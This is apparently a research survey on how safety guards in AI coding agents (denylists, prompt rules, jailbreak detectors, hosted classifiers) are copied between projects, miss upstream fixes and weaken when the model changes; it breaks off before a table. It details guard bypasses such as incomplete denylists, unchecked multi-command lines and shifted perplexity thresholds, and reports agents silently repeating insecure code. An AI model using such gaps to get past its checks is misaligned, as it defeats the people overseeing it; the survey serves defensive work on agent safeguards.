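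Some programs that install skills record where and when they got them, so Seddik could check the method against those records in 1,534 folders. The reconstructed date was within seven days of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases. The method identified the recorded source in only 26.7%, because it tends to pick a large catalogue holding the same skills instead of the repository the developer used. The dates are good enough for studying updates, but the identified sources are weak evidence of who wrote a skill.

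Without an installer's note, a copied skill usually comes with no record of its origin or version. By Seddik's reconstruction, one skill with web design guidelines reached 972 repositories through twelve generations of copies. A developer near the end of such a chain would be unlikely to hear about a correction made to the original.

Users can also copy settings from one product to another. Codex CLI offers to translate Claude Code's settings file into its own format, but this creates a second copy, and nothing keeps it in sync with the original. OpenCode avoids this problem for skills by reading Claude Code's skills folder directly, so a correction made there reaches both agents.

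### How often skill copies follow their source

Seddik found that, over the whole dataset, 20.9% of copied skills followed a later edit of their source, and 11.1% of changes reached every repository in the group that held the same version. For example, if a source has four copies and one of them takes the new version, one copy in four has followed the source, but the change has not reached the whole group. The second percentage would be low for large groups even if most owners were diligent, because a change doesn't count if even one copy misses it.

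When a single owner held all the copies, the odds that a change reached every one were 3.32 times as high as when there were several owners, after adjusting for group size, platform and content. Almost no changes reached every copy in groups with several owners. This fits the older research on clones, in which copies did less harm when one team knew where they all were.

A study of current files alone would have made the follow rate look about a third as high, because an updated copy looks exactly like a fresh copy of the latest version. Anyone counting stale guards across agent frameworks will face the same problem.

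Seddik compares the 20.9% with the 47% to 84% that He and colleagues reported for copied files, and concludes that fixes rarely reach copied skills. However, He and colleagues counted only security fixes, while Seddik counted any later edit of the source, which could be new wording or an extra example that the owner of a copy had no reason to want. Security fixes might reach copied skills more than 20.9% of the time, or less often, since copied skills have no channel for warnings.

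The skills had also had less time to change. The format was only ten months old when Seddik's data ended, whereas the median delay for copied files was 640 days, so fewer than half of those files would have shown any change after ten months.

The comparison therefore does not show that skills miss more security fixes than code does. The 20.9% is still the best available measure of how often copied agent instructions keep up with their source. Safety rules in prompts are similar text and spread between projects in a similar way, so they may well keep up no better.

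Updating a copy does not always make it safer. Modified copies of skills gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it, and Seddik traced the gains to owners switching to another version of the skill rather than editing it themselves.

About a third of copies between agents' folders now cross from one product to another, and some copies cannot fully work in their new location. Skills in other agents' folders often name tools that only Claude Code provides, and a manual check of 56 such cases confirmed all of them. If a skill's safety rule relies on a particular tool to ask the user a question, and the new agent has no such tool, the rule may have no effect.

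### Imitation of a leading product

Developers can also copy a design without copying any code. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight agent programs in April and July 2026. They judged that the similarities in April were "mostly independent rediscovery", but by July they could trace several to a particular product.

The clearest example is Codex CLI's hooks, which have almost exactly the same event names as Claude Code's. Hooks are scripts that users attach to certain moments in the agent's work, such as just before it uses a tool, and they can block the action. OpenAI's developers copied the names and general arrangement but could not simply paste in the code, because Claude Code is written in TypeScript and Codex in Rust. The shared design makes it easier for users to move their guard scripts from Claude Code to Codex.

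Hermes keeps an unusually good record of where its ideas came from. Comments in its source credit OpenCode, Codex, OpenClaw and another agent called Goose for particular ideas. One comment credits Codex's Smart Approvals feature for a guard against dangerous commands. When a command looks dangerous, Hermes can ask a second model to approve it, refuse it or pass the decision to the user. A maintainer who reads that comment knows where to look for improvements, though a correction to Codex's code may not fit a check that works differently inside.

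Such ideas can spread quickly. In April, two of the four programs made by model companies had a read-only planning mode, in which an agent can look but not change anything. By July, all four had one. It is hard to say how much of this was imitation, because most developers do not leave comments like those in Hermes.

### Coding agents that repeat what they find

When a developer asks a coding agent for a new guard, the agent may write a variation on an old one. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tests whether flaws in existing code make agents write similar flaws into new code.

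In one experiment, an agent had to write a web service in a folder next to up to five finished services that it did not need for the task. The 96 tasks covered 24 kinds of service, each in four programming frameworks. The researchers ran the tasks with secure neighbouring services, with insecure versions of the same services, and with no neighbours. A new service passed only if it worked and withstood every test attack. Averaged over three agents, insecure neighbours lowered the pass rate by 3.4 percentage points and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4, compared with no neighbours.

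The other experiment used real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a passage where the original developers had once made a memory error and asked the agent to fill in the missing code. They used 20 pairs of tasks, in which similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. The five agents' pass rate was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 points and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91% to 42%.

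The effect was probably larger here because the agents had to study the surrounding code to do the task. None of these tasks had a version without similar code, so the gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones.

When the researchers later asked the agents to review the vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When the researchers asked instead why the code was written that way, 76.5% of the explanations cited similar insecure code elsewhere in the project. Without being asked, the agents raised the problem in only 0% to 11.8% of their final messages, depending on the model. Telling the agents to be careful with existing code narrowed the gap between results with secure and insecure surrounding code, but in the web tasks it also reduced the benefit of good examples. Telling them to follow the project's style widened the gap.

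Sun and colleagues tested ordinary code, not agents' guards. Their closest result concerns path traversal, a flaw that lets a program reach files outside its permitted folder. Path traversal was one of the three kinds of flaw that increased most when neighbouring services already had them. The two-line deletion guard is meant to prevent a similar flaw, so an agent that finds the guard's faulty comparison in a repository could plausibly repeat it in a new tool.

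This route leaves the poorest record of copying. The agent may rename and restructure the code, so a clone detector could miss the copy. The commit looks like original work, and even the developer may not know that the new guard repeats an old one.

### Similar guards without copying

Hermes and OpenHands both have rules against catastrophic deletions and direct writes to a disk, and an example guard for Pi also asks before deleting whole folders. This is little evidence of copying, since anyone listing dangerous commands would probably start with these. Codex and Omnigent, a Databricks program that coordinates other agents, both use Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. That is also weak evidence of copying, because operating systems offer few ways to confine a program.

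Developers may also have read the same advice. The four programs from model companies closely match the recommendations that Anthropic published between December 2024 and September 2025. Barbaste and colleagues leave open whether the developers followed this guidance or reached the same conclusions through experience. Language models could have a similar effect if developers in two projects ask the same model for a list of risky commands. At least one guard already contains text from a model. When an OpenCode user chooses to always allow a command, the program uses a table of about 130 entries to decide how far the permission extends, and according to its source code, a language model generated that table.

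Coincidence is a good explanation for matches between short denylists and for many of the tool repositories with middling similarity scores, most of which turned out not to be clones when people read them. Thousands of identical skill files or a near-complete set of matching hook names are hard to explain that way.

When two developers wrote similar guards independently, there is no upstream fix for either to miss, but they may still have made the same mistake. Two people could easily make the deletion guard's error, comparing only the beginnings of two paths, without copying each other. Counting similar guards would therefore overstate how much copying goes on, but it could still show which projects ought to check for a flaw just found in one of them.

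## Three traced cases of copied code in AI software

File headers, project descriptions and merge messages sometimes show who copied code from whom, which can't be determined from similar code alone. Three cases have enough of this evidence to trace in some detail, and two of them involve guards.

### ShadowMQ

In November 2025, Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, reported that six programs for running AI models had read network messages in the same unsafe way, a pattern it named ShadowMQ. The programs were Meta's Llama Stack, vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. This was ordinary infrastructure code, not guard code, but few guards have a history documented this well.

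A large model often runs on several machines that exchange messages. These programs sent the messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and rebuilds the Python object inside it, using a format called pickle. A pickle message can contain instructions as well as data, and Python runs those instructions while rebuilding the object. This is safe only if every message comes from a trusted part of the same system, but the programs did not check who had sent a message. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to working model servers, but did not report how many belonged to the six programs.

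There is good evidence of copying for two of the six programs. The unsafe file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo traced the code in Modular's server to both vLLM and SGLang. For the other programs, Oligo's report describes nearly identical patterns but gives no specific evidence of copying. Several teams could have called the same library function independently, especially since, as Oligo points out, documentation rarely warns about it and coding assistants tend to repeat common examples. The published evidence does not trace vLLM's code back to Meta, although The Hacker News described Meta's flaw as the root cause of the rest.

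The developers repaired their programs at different times and in different ways:

| Program | Date | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a check that a message comes from someone with a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
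| SGLang | Incomplete in November 2025 | Later repairs covered other parts of the program |
| Sarathi-Serve | None by November 2025 | Unknown since then |

Oligo counted vLLM as fixed, while The Hacker News listed the flaw as not fixed but addressed by the change of default. Both descriptions are reasonable, because most users would get the safe engine but the old engine still had the flaw.

The repairs seem to have come about because Oligo reported the problem to each project in turn. There is no sign that a fix in one program prompted a fix in another. A fix would also have been hard to pass on, because vLLM's developers had moved to a different engine instead of correcting the file, so people who had adapted the file had no correction to copy. Modular's developers repaired their server within about a month of vLLM's change, but with their own solution. The strict test used by He and colleagues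 looks for upstream's exact corrected file, so it would miss a repair like that.

In SGLang, the pattern lasted into 2026. On March 12, 2026, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published two more cases, one in the module that generates images and other media and one in a module that splits a model's work between machines. A script for replaying crash records had a related flaw. Orca Security reported at publication that none of the three had a fix. A week later, the contributor zwang86 (2026) proposed a repair in *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*. The maintainers merged it on March 27, and CERT/CC lists version 0.5.10 as the corrected release.

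*CVE-2026-3059* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 0.5.5 as the first affected version of the media module. The flaw in that module probably came from newer code rather than the original adaptation from vLLM. SGLang's developers may have copied their own older code or repeated a familiar way of reading messages. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) described the same pattern in another part of SGLang, a backup system. Fixing the known cases had not removed all the others, and it is unclear whether the file adapted from vLLM ever received a complete fix.

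### The denylists of nanobot and PicoClaw

The second case is a guard that checks each shell command against a denylist before an agent runs it. Both nanobot and PicoClaw have this guard. HKUDS, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, launched nanobot, a small personal assistant agent written in Python, on February 2, 2026. One week later, the hardware company Sipeed launched PicoClaw, a similar agent written in Go for very cheap computers.

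Sipeed has been open about the connection between the two projects, but its description of that connection has changed. In February, Sipeed's *PicoClaw* (2026) described the program as inspired by nanobot and "refactored from the ground up in Go", with an AI agent driving the whole migration and writing 95% of the core code. By June, Sipeed was describing PicoClaw as written from scratch and "not a fork of OpenClaw, NanoBot, or any other project", though it still credited nanobot as the inspiration and mentioned a migration. These statements are compatible because a port does not start from the original's files or commit history.

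PicoClaw did keep some of nanobot's original text. In a copy of an early PicoClaw README, the last step in connecting the agent to Discord is to run `nanobot gateway`, which is a nanobot command. By February 13, Sipeed had corrected the line to `picoclaw gateway`.

The guards themselves are very similar. Both belong to a component called `ExecTool`, in a file named `shell.py` in nanobot and `shell.go` in PicoClaw. The checking function is `_guard_command` in one and `guardCommand` in the other. Documentation for nanobot from spring 2026 lists rules against the following, in this order:

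- recursive deletion on Linux and macOS
- forced or quiet file deletion on Windows
- removal of whole folders on Windows
- disk formatting
- low-level disk copying
- shutdown and restart commands
- fork bombs, which freeze a computer by starting endless processes.

The list in PicoClaw's documentation from the same season starts with the same rules in the same order, apart from one extra rule against writing directly to a disk. Both programs give the same message when they refuse a command: "Command blocked by safety guard (dangerous pattern detected)".

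Short denylists often overlap by coincidence, but the matching names and message are much harder to explain that way. So are the two Windows rules, since Sipeed was promoting PicoClaw mainly for small Linux boards. Most likely, the AI agent translated nanobot's guard along with the rest of the program. However, the evidence shows only a resemblance. The comparison uses documentation written after both launches rather than the two source files from early February, and Sipeed's statements are about the whole program and don't mention the guard.

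#### An incomplete list

On May 27, 2026, PicoClaw's guard received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The entry, reproduced in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities as *CVE-2026-36045* (2026), covers PicoClaw up to version 0.1.2. The guard relied on a denylist of eight text patterns to catch every dangerous command, and the entry calls that list incomplete. The entry does not name the patterns, but they were probably the seven kinds of rule that nanobot's documentation also lists, plus the rule about writing to a disk.

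PicoClaw's developers had lengthened the list before the CVE entry appeared. The spring documentation shows 31 patterns, including rules about administrator rights, package installation, containers and remote connections. *fix(security): close shell denylist bypass vectors* (GoCeylan, 2026), a proposal dated February 26, already refers to rules beyond the eight that were likely in the original list. The list had therefore probably grown within three weeks of PicoClaw's launch and three months before the CVE.

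The public records disagree about what happened next:

- OSV's record names a commit as the fix and lists only versions 0.0.1 and 0.1.1 as affected, although its own description includes 0.1.2.
- The Go language's vulnerability database, reproduced in OSV's *GO-2026-5867* (2026), links to a different commit as the fix. It gives no corrected version, which implies that every release is affected, and marks the entry as unreviewed.
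- GitLab's *CVE-2026-36045* (2026) lists all versions up to 0.1.2 and states that no solution is available.

A developer who scanned the same copy of PicoClaw with tools based on these databases could get three different answers. Part of the difficulty may be that nobody can say when a denylist stops being "incomplete". Whether such a list should count as a security boundary at all depends on the threat model.

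PicoClaw's developers never merged two proposals to strengthen the guard further. GoCeylan wanted to add missing rules, move the list into a separate text file and test every pattern automatically. A reviewer approved the work, but the project's bot closed it on March 25 after two weeks without activity. The same day, the bot closed an older proposal by AlexanderGalkin95, *fix(security): harden sandbox*. Reviewers had agreed that it addressed real weaknesses but objected that some of the new rules would block ordinary work, such as running a single line of Python. One suggested splitting it into smaller changes. PicoClaw's developers may have adopted some of these ideas elsewhere, but a person who copied the guard in the meantime would not have received them.

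#### Changes in nanobot

nanobot's guard had problems of its own, and chengyongru's *fix* (2026) corrected three of them on May 2:

- The guard consulted the denylist before the allowlist, so a user could not make a narrow exception, such as permitting deletion in a temporary folder. After the change, a match with the allowlist exempts a command from the denylist.
- Any rules that a user added replaced the built-in list, so a user who added one rule lost all the defaults. The guard now adds the user's rules to its own.
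- A refusal ended the agent's turn, in some cases without telling the user. The model now sees an ordinary error and can try something else.

An early version of the third change also let the model continue after the guard had refused a connection to an internal network address, which is more serious. This mistake was caught in review before the merge, and chengyongru made those refusals final again and added a test to keep them final.

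The spring documentation for PicoClaw describes the same treatment of exceptions and added rules. It is unclear which project had it first. Either project could have copied the other, or both teams could have been responding to the same complaint from users.

In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19243* (2026) reported another flaw in nanobot's guard, affecting versions up to 0.2.1. The guard checked a line containing several commands as a whole instead of checking each command. According to nanobot's maintainers, five separate reports had this same cause. They fixed it in version 0.3.0 by checking every part of the line against the allowlist. Neither this entry nor the PicoClaw entry mentions the other project, so if PicoClaw's guard has the same flaw, its maintainers would have to learn of it by reading about nanobot.

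#### What the forks took over

On May 3, one day after chengyongru's change, the owner of a nanobot fork called bibistellar merged it. The two versions of the guard file conflicted because the owner had earlier removed the rule against recursive deletion. According to the merge message, which is in Chinese, the owner kept that rule out and accepted upstream's new denylist patterns.

The fix reached the fork almost immediately, but the fork's guard still lacked one of its most important rules. Someone comparing only the two files would think the guard was outdated or damaged. The merge message shows that the fork's owner deliberately kept the difference, though it doesn't give a reason. If the rule had been interfering with routine clean-up, upstream's change offered a safer solution, because a user could now keep the rule and allow deletion only in chosen folders.

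A fork of PicoClaw also took over a guard change quickly. On February 12, upstream's developers merged a check that keeps the agent's tools inside its workspace folder, and the pull request on PicoClaw (2026) shows that the fork merged it five days later. Both forks were much faster than the median delay of 508 days that He and colleagues found for vulnerable files in forks. However, these two cases are visible because the forks' owners merged the changes. GitHub adds a note to the upstream page when a fork takes over a commit that refers to it, but not when a fork ignores one. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists about 4,200 forks of PicoClaw. Any that date from the first weeks and have merged nothing since still contain the shorter list.

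### Rules taken from six coding tools

ToolRegistry Hub's developers surveyed six coding tools for their denylist: Claude Code, Codex, Aider, Kilo Code, Cline/Roo Code (which they count as one) and Pi. They kept the patterns that these tools most commonly block. The denylist, which users cannot switch off, covers destructive file commands, administrator rights, running downloaded code, fork bombs, shutdowns, and Git commands that discard work.

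The documentation is the only evidence of where the rules came from, but it is a direct statement by the people who chose them. It does not suggest that they copied any code, and it does not identify which rule came from which tool or which versions they looked at. If the developers of Codex found a mistake in one of their rules, ToolRegistry Hub's maintainers would have no record of whether their list contained a version of it.

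The documentation also lists the tool's limitations. It has no operating-system sandbox, and its developers advise users to run it in a container or virtual machine. It has no approval prompts, which the developers attribute to a limit of the Model Context Protocol. It recognises commands by matching text patterns rather than parsing them as a shell would.

Without those parts, the same rule, which was meant to make people stop and think, becomes a ban. For example, `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, which can be disastrous but is sometimes what the user asked for. In an agent with approval prompts, a rule that matches this command can trigger a prompt, and the user can approve it. ToolRegistry Hub always refuses a matching command, which gives a developer whose agent needs it a reason to give the agent a less protected tool.

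If an agent proposes a harmful command that no rule covers, Codex's sandbox can still limit what the command touches. ToolRegistry Hub's tool passes the command to the shell, which runs it with whatever rights the surrounding program has. A gap in the list that was tolerable in one of the surveyed tools can therefore matter much more in ToolRegistry Hub, unless the developer has followed the advice about containers. The six tools did not all have the same protection, though. Pi, for instance, has no built-in sandbox either.

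Choosing the most common patterns also tends to drop rules found in only one tool. Rules that several tools share are likely to cover well-known accidents, but a rule found in only one may exist because its developers saw something go wrong that the others had not. Frequency is also not much evidence of quality, as Fischer and colleagues found with popular but insecure snippets on Stack Overflow.

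The arrangement is better than ordinary copying in one respect, because developers can install ToolRegistry Hub as a package and get corrections to its list through a normal update. But someone would have to repeat the survey to bring later changes in the six surveyed tools into ToolRegistry Hub.

A copied guard can at least include a warning about its limits. A user of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, shared a command guard on LM Studio's site. The file, *src / safety / guard.ts*, opens with a comment describing the guard as a safety net and "not a security boundary". According to the comment, the container around the agent provides the real isolation. Another user's copy on the site is labelled as a fork, names the project it came from and still has the whole comment. Anyone who reuses it can see that the guard depends on a container. If someone moved the file, comment included,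 to an agent without a container, the next reader could learn from the comment what was missing.

### The copies compared

The table separates the individual copies, since the evidence for them differs even within a case.

| What was copied | Evidence of derivation | Time to fix | Record of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's message code, in SGLang | Strong: a header in the file | Still incomplete six months after vLLM's change | Names the project |
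| The same code, in Modular Max Server | Good: traced by Oligo | About one month after vLLM's change | None reported |
| Similar code in Llama Stack, TensorRT-LLM and Sarathi-Serve | Resemblance only | October 2024, May 2025, and none by November 2025 | None reported |
| nanobot's denylist, in PicoClaw | Strong resemblance, in a program its makers describe as a migration | List extended within about three weeks of launch, three months before the CVE | Credits nanobot for the program, not for the guard |
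| nanobot's guard, in the bibistellar fork | Certain: shared commit history | One day, with one rule deliberately left out | Full history and a merge message |
| Rules from six coding tools, in ToolRegistry Hub | Good: stated in the documentation | No upstream fix to follow | Names the tools, but no versions or sources for single rules |

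## Whether a copied guard still works with a different model

A copied guard can match its upstream version line for line and still protect less if the agent uses a different model. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), providers withdraw commercial models roughly every 12 months, and every product built on them has to switch. A guard that stays in a framework for three years will probably outlast several models. Many open-source frameworks also let users choose the model, so one guard may have to work with a dozen models at once.

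### One guard, two models

Most guards catch some forms of an unsafe action better than others. Let $c(f)$ be a guard's catch rate for form $f$, and let $s_m(f)$ be the share of model $m$'s unsafe proposals that take that form. The guard's catch rate with that model is then

$$C_m = \sum_f s_m(f)\,c(f)$$

A guard against deleting files outside a project folder might work very well when the agent calls a deletion tool, slightly less well when it types a shell command, and badly when it writes a script and runs that. These numbers are invented:

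| Form of unsafe deletion | Guard's catch rate | Model A's share | Model B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion tool | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Shell command | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Script | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With model A, the guard catches 93.2% of the unsafe proposals (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.932). With model B, which writes scripts more often, the same calculation gives 52.7%.

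Suppose that B is also the more careful model. In 10,000 tasks, A proposes 200 unsafe deletions and B proposes only 50. About 14 of A's deletions get past the guard, compared with about 24 of B's, so switching to the more careful model lets more unsafe deletions through. B would have to propose fewer than about 29 to do less harm than A.

The guard's log would show about 186 blocked actions with A and 26 with B, so a developer who looked only at the log might wrongly conclude that the new model hardly needs a guard. To estimate the share of unsafe actions that the guard blocks with each model, the developer would also need a record of the ones it missed.

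The formula treats $c(f)$ as fixed, which is right for a denylist because it gives the same answer to the same command whichever model wrote it. This assumption fails for a guard that itself uses a model, such as a classifier or a score with a threshold, because its catch rates change when someone replaces that model. Safety rules in the prompt and the agent's model's training to refuse both act before there is a proposal to check, so they mainly change how many unsafe actions the agent's model proposes.

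### Prompt rules written for an older model

Model makers tell developers not to assume that a prompt will work with a different model. In its guide to GPT-4.1, quoted in *Prompt Migration* (2025), OpenAI warns that prompts tuned for other models "may not immediately work" because GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules. A copied rule such as "be careful with the user's files" could become less effective if an older model treated it as an instruction to ask first and GPT-4.1 does not.

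A year later, OpenAI advised removing instructions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes its recommendation to treat GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for, not a drop-in replacement". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, older prompts often specify the process in too much detail because earlier models needed more help, and this detail can now get in the way. In a separate checklist, OpenAI makes an exception for steps that the product requires, which presumably include asking for approval.

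Emphasis can also affect a newer model differently. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than their predecessors. Wording like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool", which older models may have needed, can make these two overuse a tool. The advice is about tools in general, but if a copied safety rule in capitals had the same effect, the agent might ask for approval so often that people stopped reading the requests.

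The same guide contains a clear example of a safety rule tied to a model. For applications where people might ask about medicine doses, Anthropic supplies a block of text telling the model to take a child's dose from the product's label, not from memory. The block comes in several versions, and developers are supposed to copy the one for their model exactly. Some versions forbid the model to state any amount unless the label is in the conversation. One adds that adults asking about their own medicine should get the standard dose as usual, and another adds a rule for people who mention emotional distress. The block never names the model it is for, so a developer who copies it from another project cannot tell whether it is the right version.

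A copied guard that makes the agent explain its thinking before a risky command could backfire with a different model. Claude Fable 5, for example, has a safety classifier that checks for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions to write out its reasoning in the reply can trigger a refusal, after which an application may pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8. The guard could therefore stop legitimate work or send the request to a model the developer had not planned to use.

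Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) says the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The post explains that developers once gave Claude strong rules to avoid worst cases such as deleting files, but it reports no safety tests. Its main example of a dropped rule is about comments in code.

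Anyone who copied the longer prompt still has rules that upstream has dropped for its newest models, but keeping them may be harmless. Copying the shorter prompt into an agent that runs an older model seems riskier, because Anthropic justified the cuts by saying that newer models have better judgement.

Some model upgrades don't require new prompts. For example, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, prompts written for Fable 5 should work well on Fable 5.1 without changes.

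### Safety prompts tested on several models

The advice in these guides is mostly about the quality of the agent's work, but several experiments measured how much protection the same safety prompt gives with different models.

*AEGIS* (2025) improved a prompt for catching prompt injection over eight rounds against an automated attacker, using GPT-4.1-mini, and then tried the finished prompt unchanged on three other models:

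| Model | Attacks caught before tuning | Attacks caught after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (used for tuning) | 8% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% |

Tuning the prompt for one model raised the share of attacks caught by all four, but by very different amounts. GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest rate even though it is in the same family as the model used for tuning, so a developer can't assume that a prompt will work equally well within a family. The weaker models did worse, which suggests that a guard prompt is most likely to fail when moved to a smaller, cheaper model. These rates count only attacks, so a model that flagged every message would score 100%, and the 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash does not on its own show that the prompt works better on that model.

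*SafeRedirect* (2026) tested a system prompt meant to stop models producing harmful content while they complete a task. With this prompt, the average rate of unsafe results was 0% for GPT-5.2, 0.3% for GLM-5, 17.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26.7% for MiniMax M2.7. Gemini's rate ranged from 1% to 33% across three tasks. Some of the difference between models existed without the prompt, since GLM-5 was less vulnerable to begin with.

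*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) also found that safety instructions in the system prompt helped less than a guardrail outside it. It tested both on six models. The instructions had small or inconsistent effects on the stronger models, and their largest gain was 5.5 points, on DeepSeek-V3.2. The guardrail raised every model's score, by between 2.8 points on GPT-5.2 Pro and 7.7 on DeepSeek-V3.2. Stronger models may have gained less because they made fewer mistakes for the guardrail to correct, so a smaller gain does not mean that the guardrail had gone stale.

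A smaller test in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) suggests the same conclusion. A paraphrasing defence gave different results on two models, but the evidence is weak because the test used only 20 prompts per model.

It is therefore well established that the same safety prompt can protect much less with one model than with another. But researchers wrote or tuned the prompts in these experiments rather than taking them from agent frameworks, so we can still only infer how much protection copied prompt rules lose in practice.

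### Thresholds computed with GPT-2

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source library of checks for applications that use language models, includes two detectors with thresholds that depend on an old model. They look for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Both use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

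$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity and a string of random characters has a high one.

NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* explains where the thresholds came from. One detector divides the length of the input by its perplexity and blocks anything above 89.79, which was the mean for the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's test data. On those data, it caught 31.19% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.44% of harmless prompts. The other measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of the input, where some automated attacks add strings of odd text, and blocks anything above 1845.65. That was the second-lowest value among 50 such attacks, so the detector caught 49 of them. It wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless prompts.

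NVIDIA calculates perplexity with GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019. The current documentation still includes both detectors, with the same model and thresholds that NVIDIA's *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* lists for version 0.14.0. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.22.0 mention no change to either detector.

GPT-2 Large produces the scores whichever model the agent uses, and NVIDIA sets it by name in the library's code, so the thresholds still match the model that produces the scores. GPT-2 Large's age therefore doesn't make the thresholds stale, but they would no longer match the scores if a better model replaced it.

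NVIDIA's sample configuration contains both thresholds but does not mention GPT-2, so a developer could copy them into a detector that uses a newer model, which predicts most text better and so gives it a lower perplexity. Two invented examples show how this could cause errors. A harmless prompt with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 40 scores 50 on the length test and passes, but if the newer model halves the perplexity to 20, the score rises to 100 and the detector blocks the prompt. An attack string whose perplexity falls from 2,400 to 1,600 drops below the other threshold and gets through. Neither detector would report an error. These failures are inferred from how the scores work, not measured.

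NVIDIA intends these detectors only for English and warns that they raise many more false alarms on other text, including code. A coding agent would therefore have trouble with them even if nobody changed the model.

NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* specifies that its trained jailbreak classifier takes an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents a text, and that the embedding must come from one of two named models. Another model might well produce a list of the same length. The classifier could then run normally but return meaningless answers.

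### Classifiers that change or disappear

Some guards send each action to a classifier that a provider hosts and can withdraw. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined what happened to open-source applications when providers retired the models they used. In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations, about 8%, the application had failed silently because its error-handling code turned the provider's error message into an apology, an empty result or a constant answer. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In another project, an analysis feature failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

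These were ordinary features, and there is no comparable count for guards. But the same error-handling code would be much more dangerous in a guard. If a copied guard treats an empty result as "nothing found", it will approve every action once the classifier is no longer available. Codex CLI instead refuses any action it cannot get reviewed, so a retired reviewer model would stop the agent from working and lead someone to investigate.

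Changing the model's name in the code does not always repair such a guard. In *When the Model Retires*, 7.5% of the code changes involved altered parameters, because some replacement models rejected settings that the old ones accepted.

A replacement classifier may also need a different prompt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models, each with its own prompt template, and compared their accuracy across templates. It also found that Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B sometimes wrote harmful material, such as disinformation articles, instead of classifying a request. A framework that accepts only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot parse such a reply as a verdict, so the outcome again depends on how the copied code handles an unrecognised answer.

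### Relying on the model to refuse

A denylist with obvious gaps can look adequate if the model rarely tries the harmful actions it fails to block. The developer may then attribute the model's safe behavior to the code.

*ChannelGuard* (2026) traced which part of a system first stopped each attack in more than 5,700 runs with five agent models. Similar safety scores had different causes. When attacks came through tools or the agent's memory, the GPT-5 agent relied heavily on a filter run by Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, while Claude and Llama mostly resisted the attacks on their own. If a developer copied all of the GPT-5 agent's code but ran it through a provider without that filter, much of the protection would be missing.

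The difference was large for malicious instructions in the user's own message. Qwen and Llama, which ran without a provider's filter, followed 80% and 77% of them. Adding checks that the application controls cut these rates to 3% and 10%. This is direct evidence that the same agent setup can be much less safe with another model, and that code outside the model can compensate for most of the difference.

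A more capable model can also break an assumption about what a model can't do. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of an access token, a credential that lets an agent use an outside service. Developers often limit the token's rights so that little can go wrong if an attacker gets the agent to misuse it. Anthropic's engineers point out that this assumes there are things Claude can't do with a limited token, and that Claude keeps getting smarter.

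Anthropic's solution was to keep tokens out of the sandbox where the agent's code runs. For Git, the framework sets up access when it creates the sandbox, and the agent can then push and pull without handling the token. For other services, a proxy fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call. Anthropic does not report any case of a limited token failing in this way, so the loss of protection is plausible but has not been measured. The redesign still seems sensible because it does not depend on predicting what the next model will be able to do.

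### Guards that depend less on the model

A deterministic check on the final action is the best candidate for a guard that survives a change of model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, provide a useful test, though with household robots in a simulator and not coding agents. They gave the robots 300 unsafe instructions, disguised with five kinds of attack, and ran six guards first with GPT-4o as the robot's planner and then with DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows how often each guard failed to intervene, using the versions that read only text:

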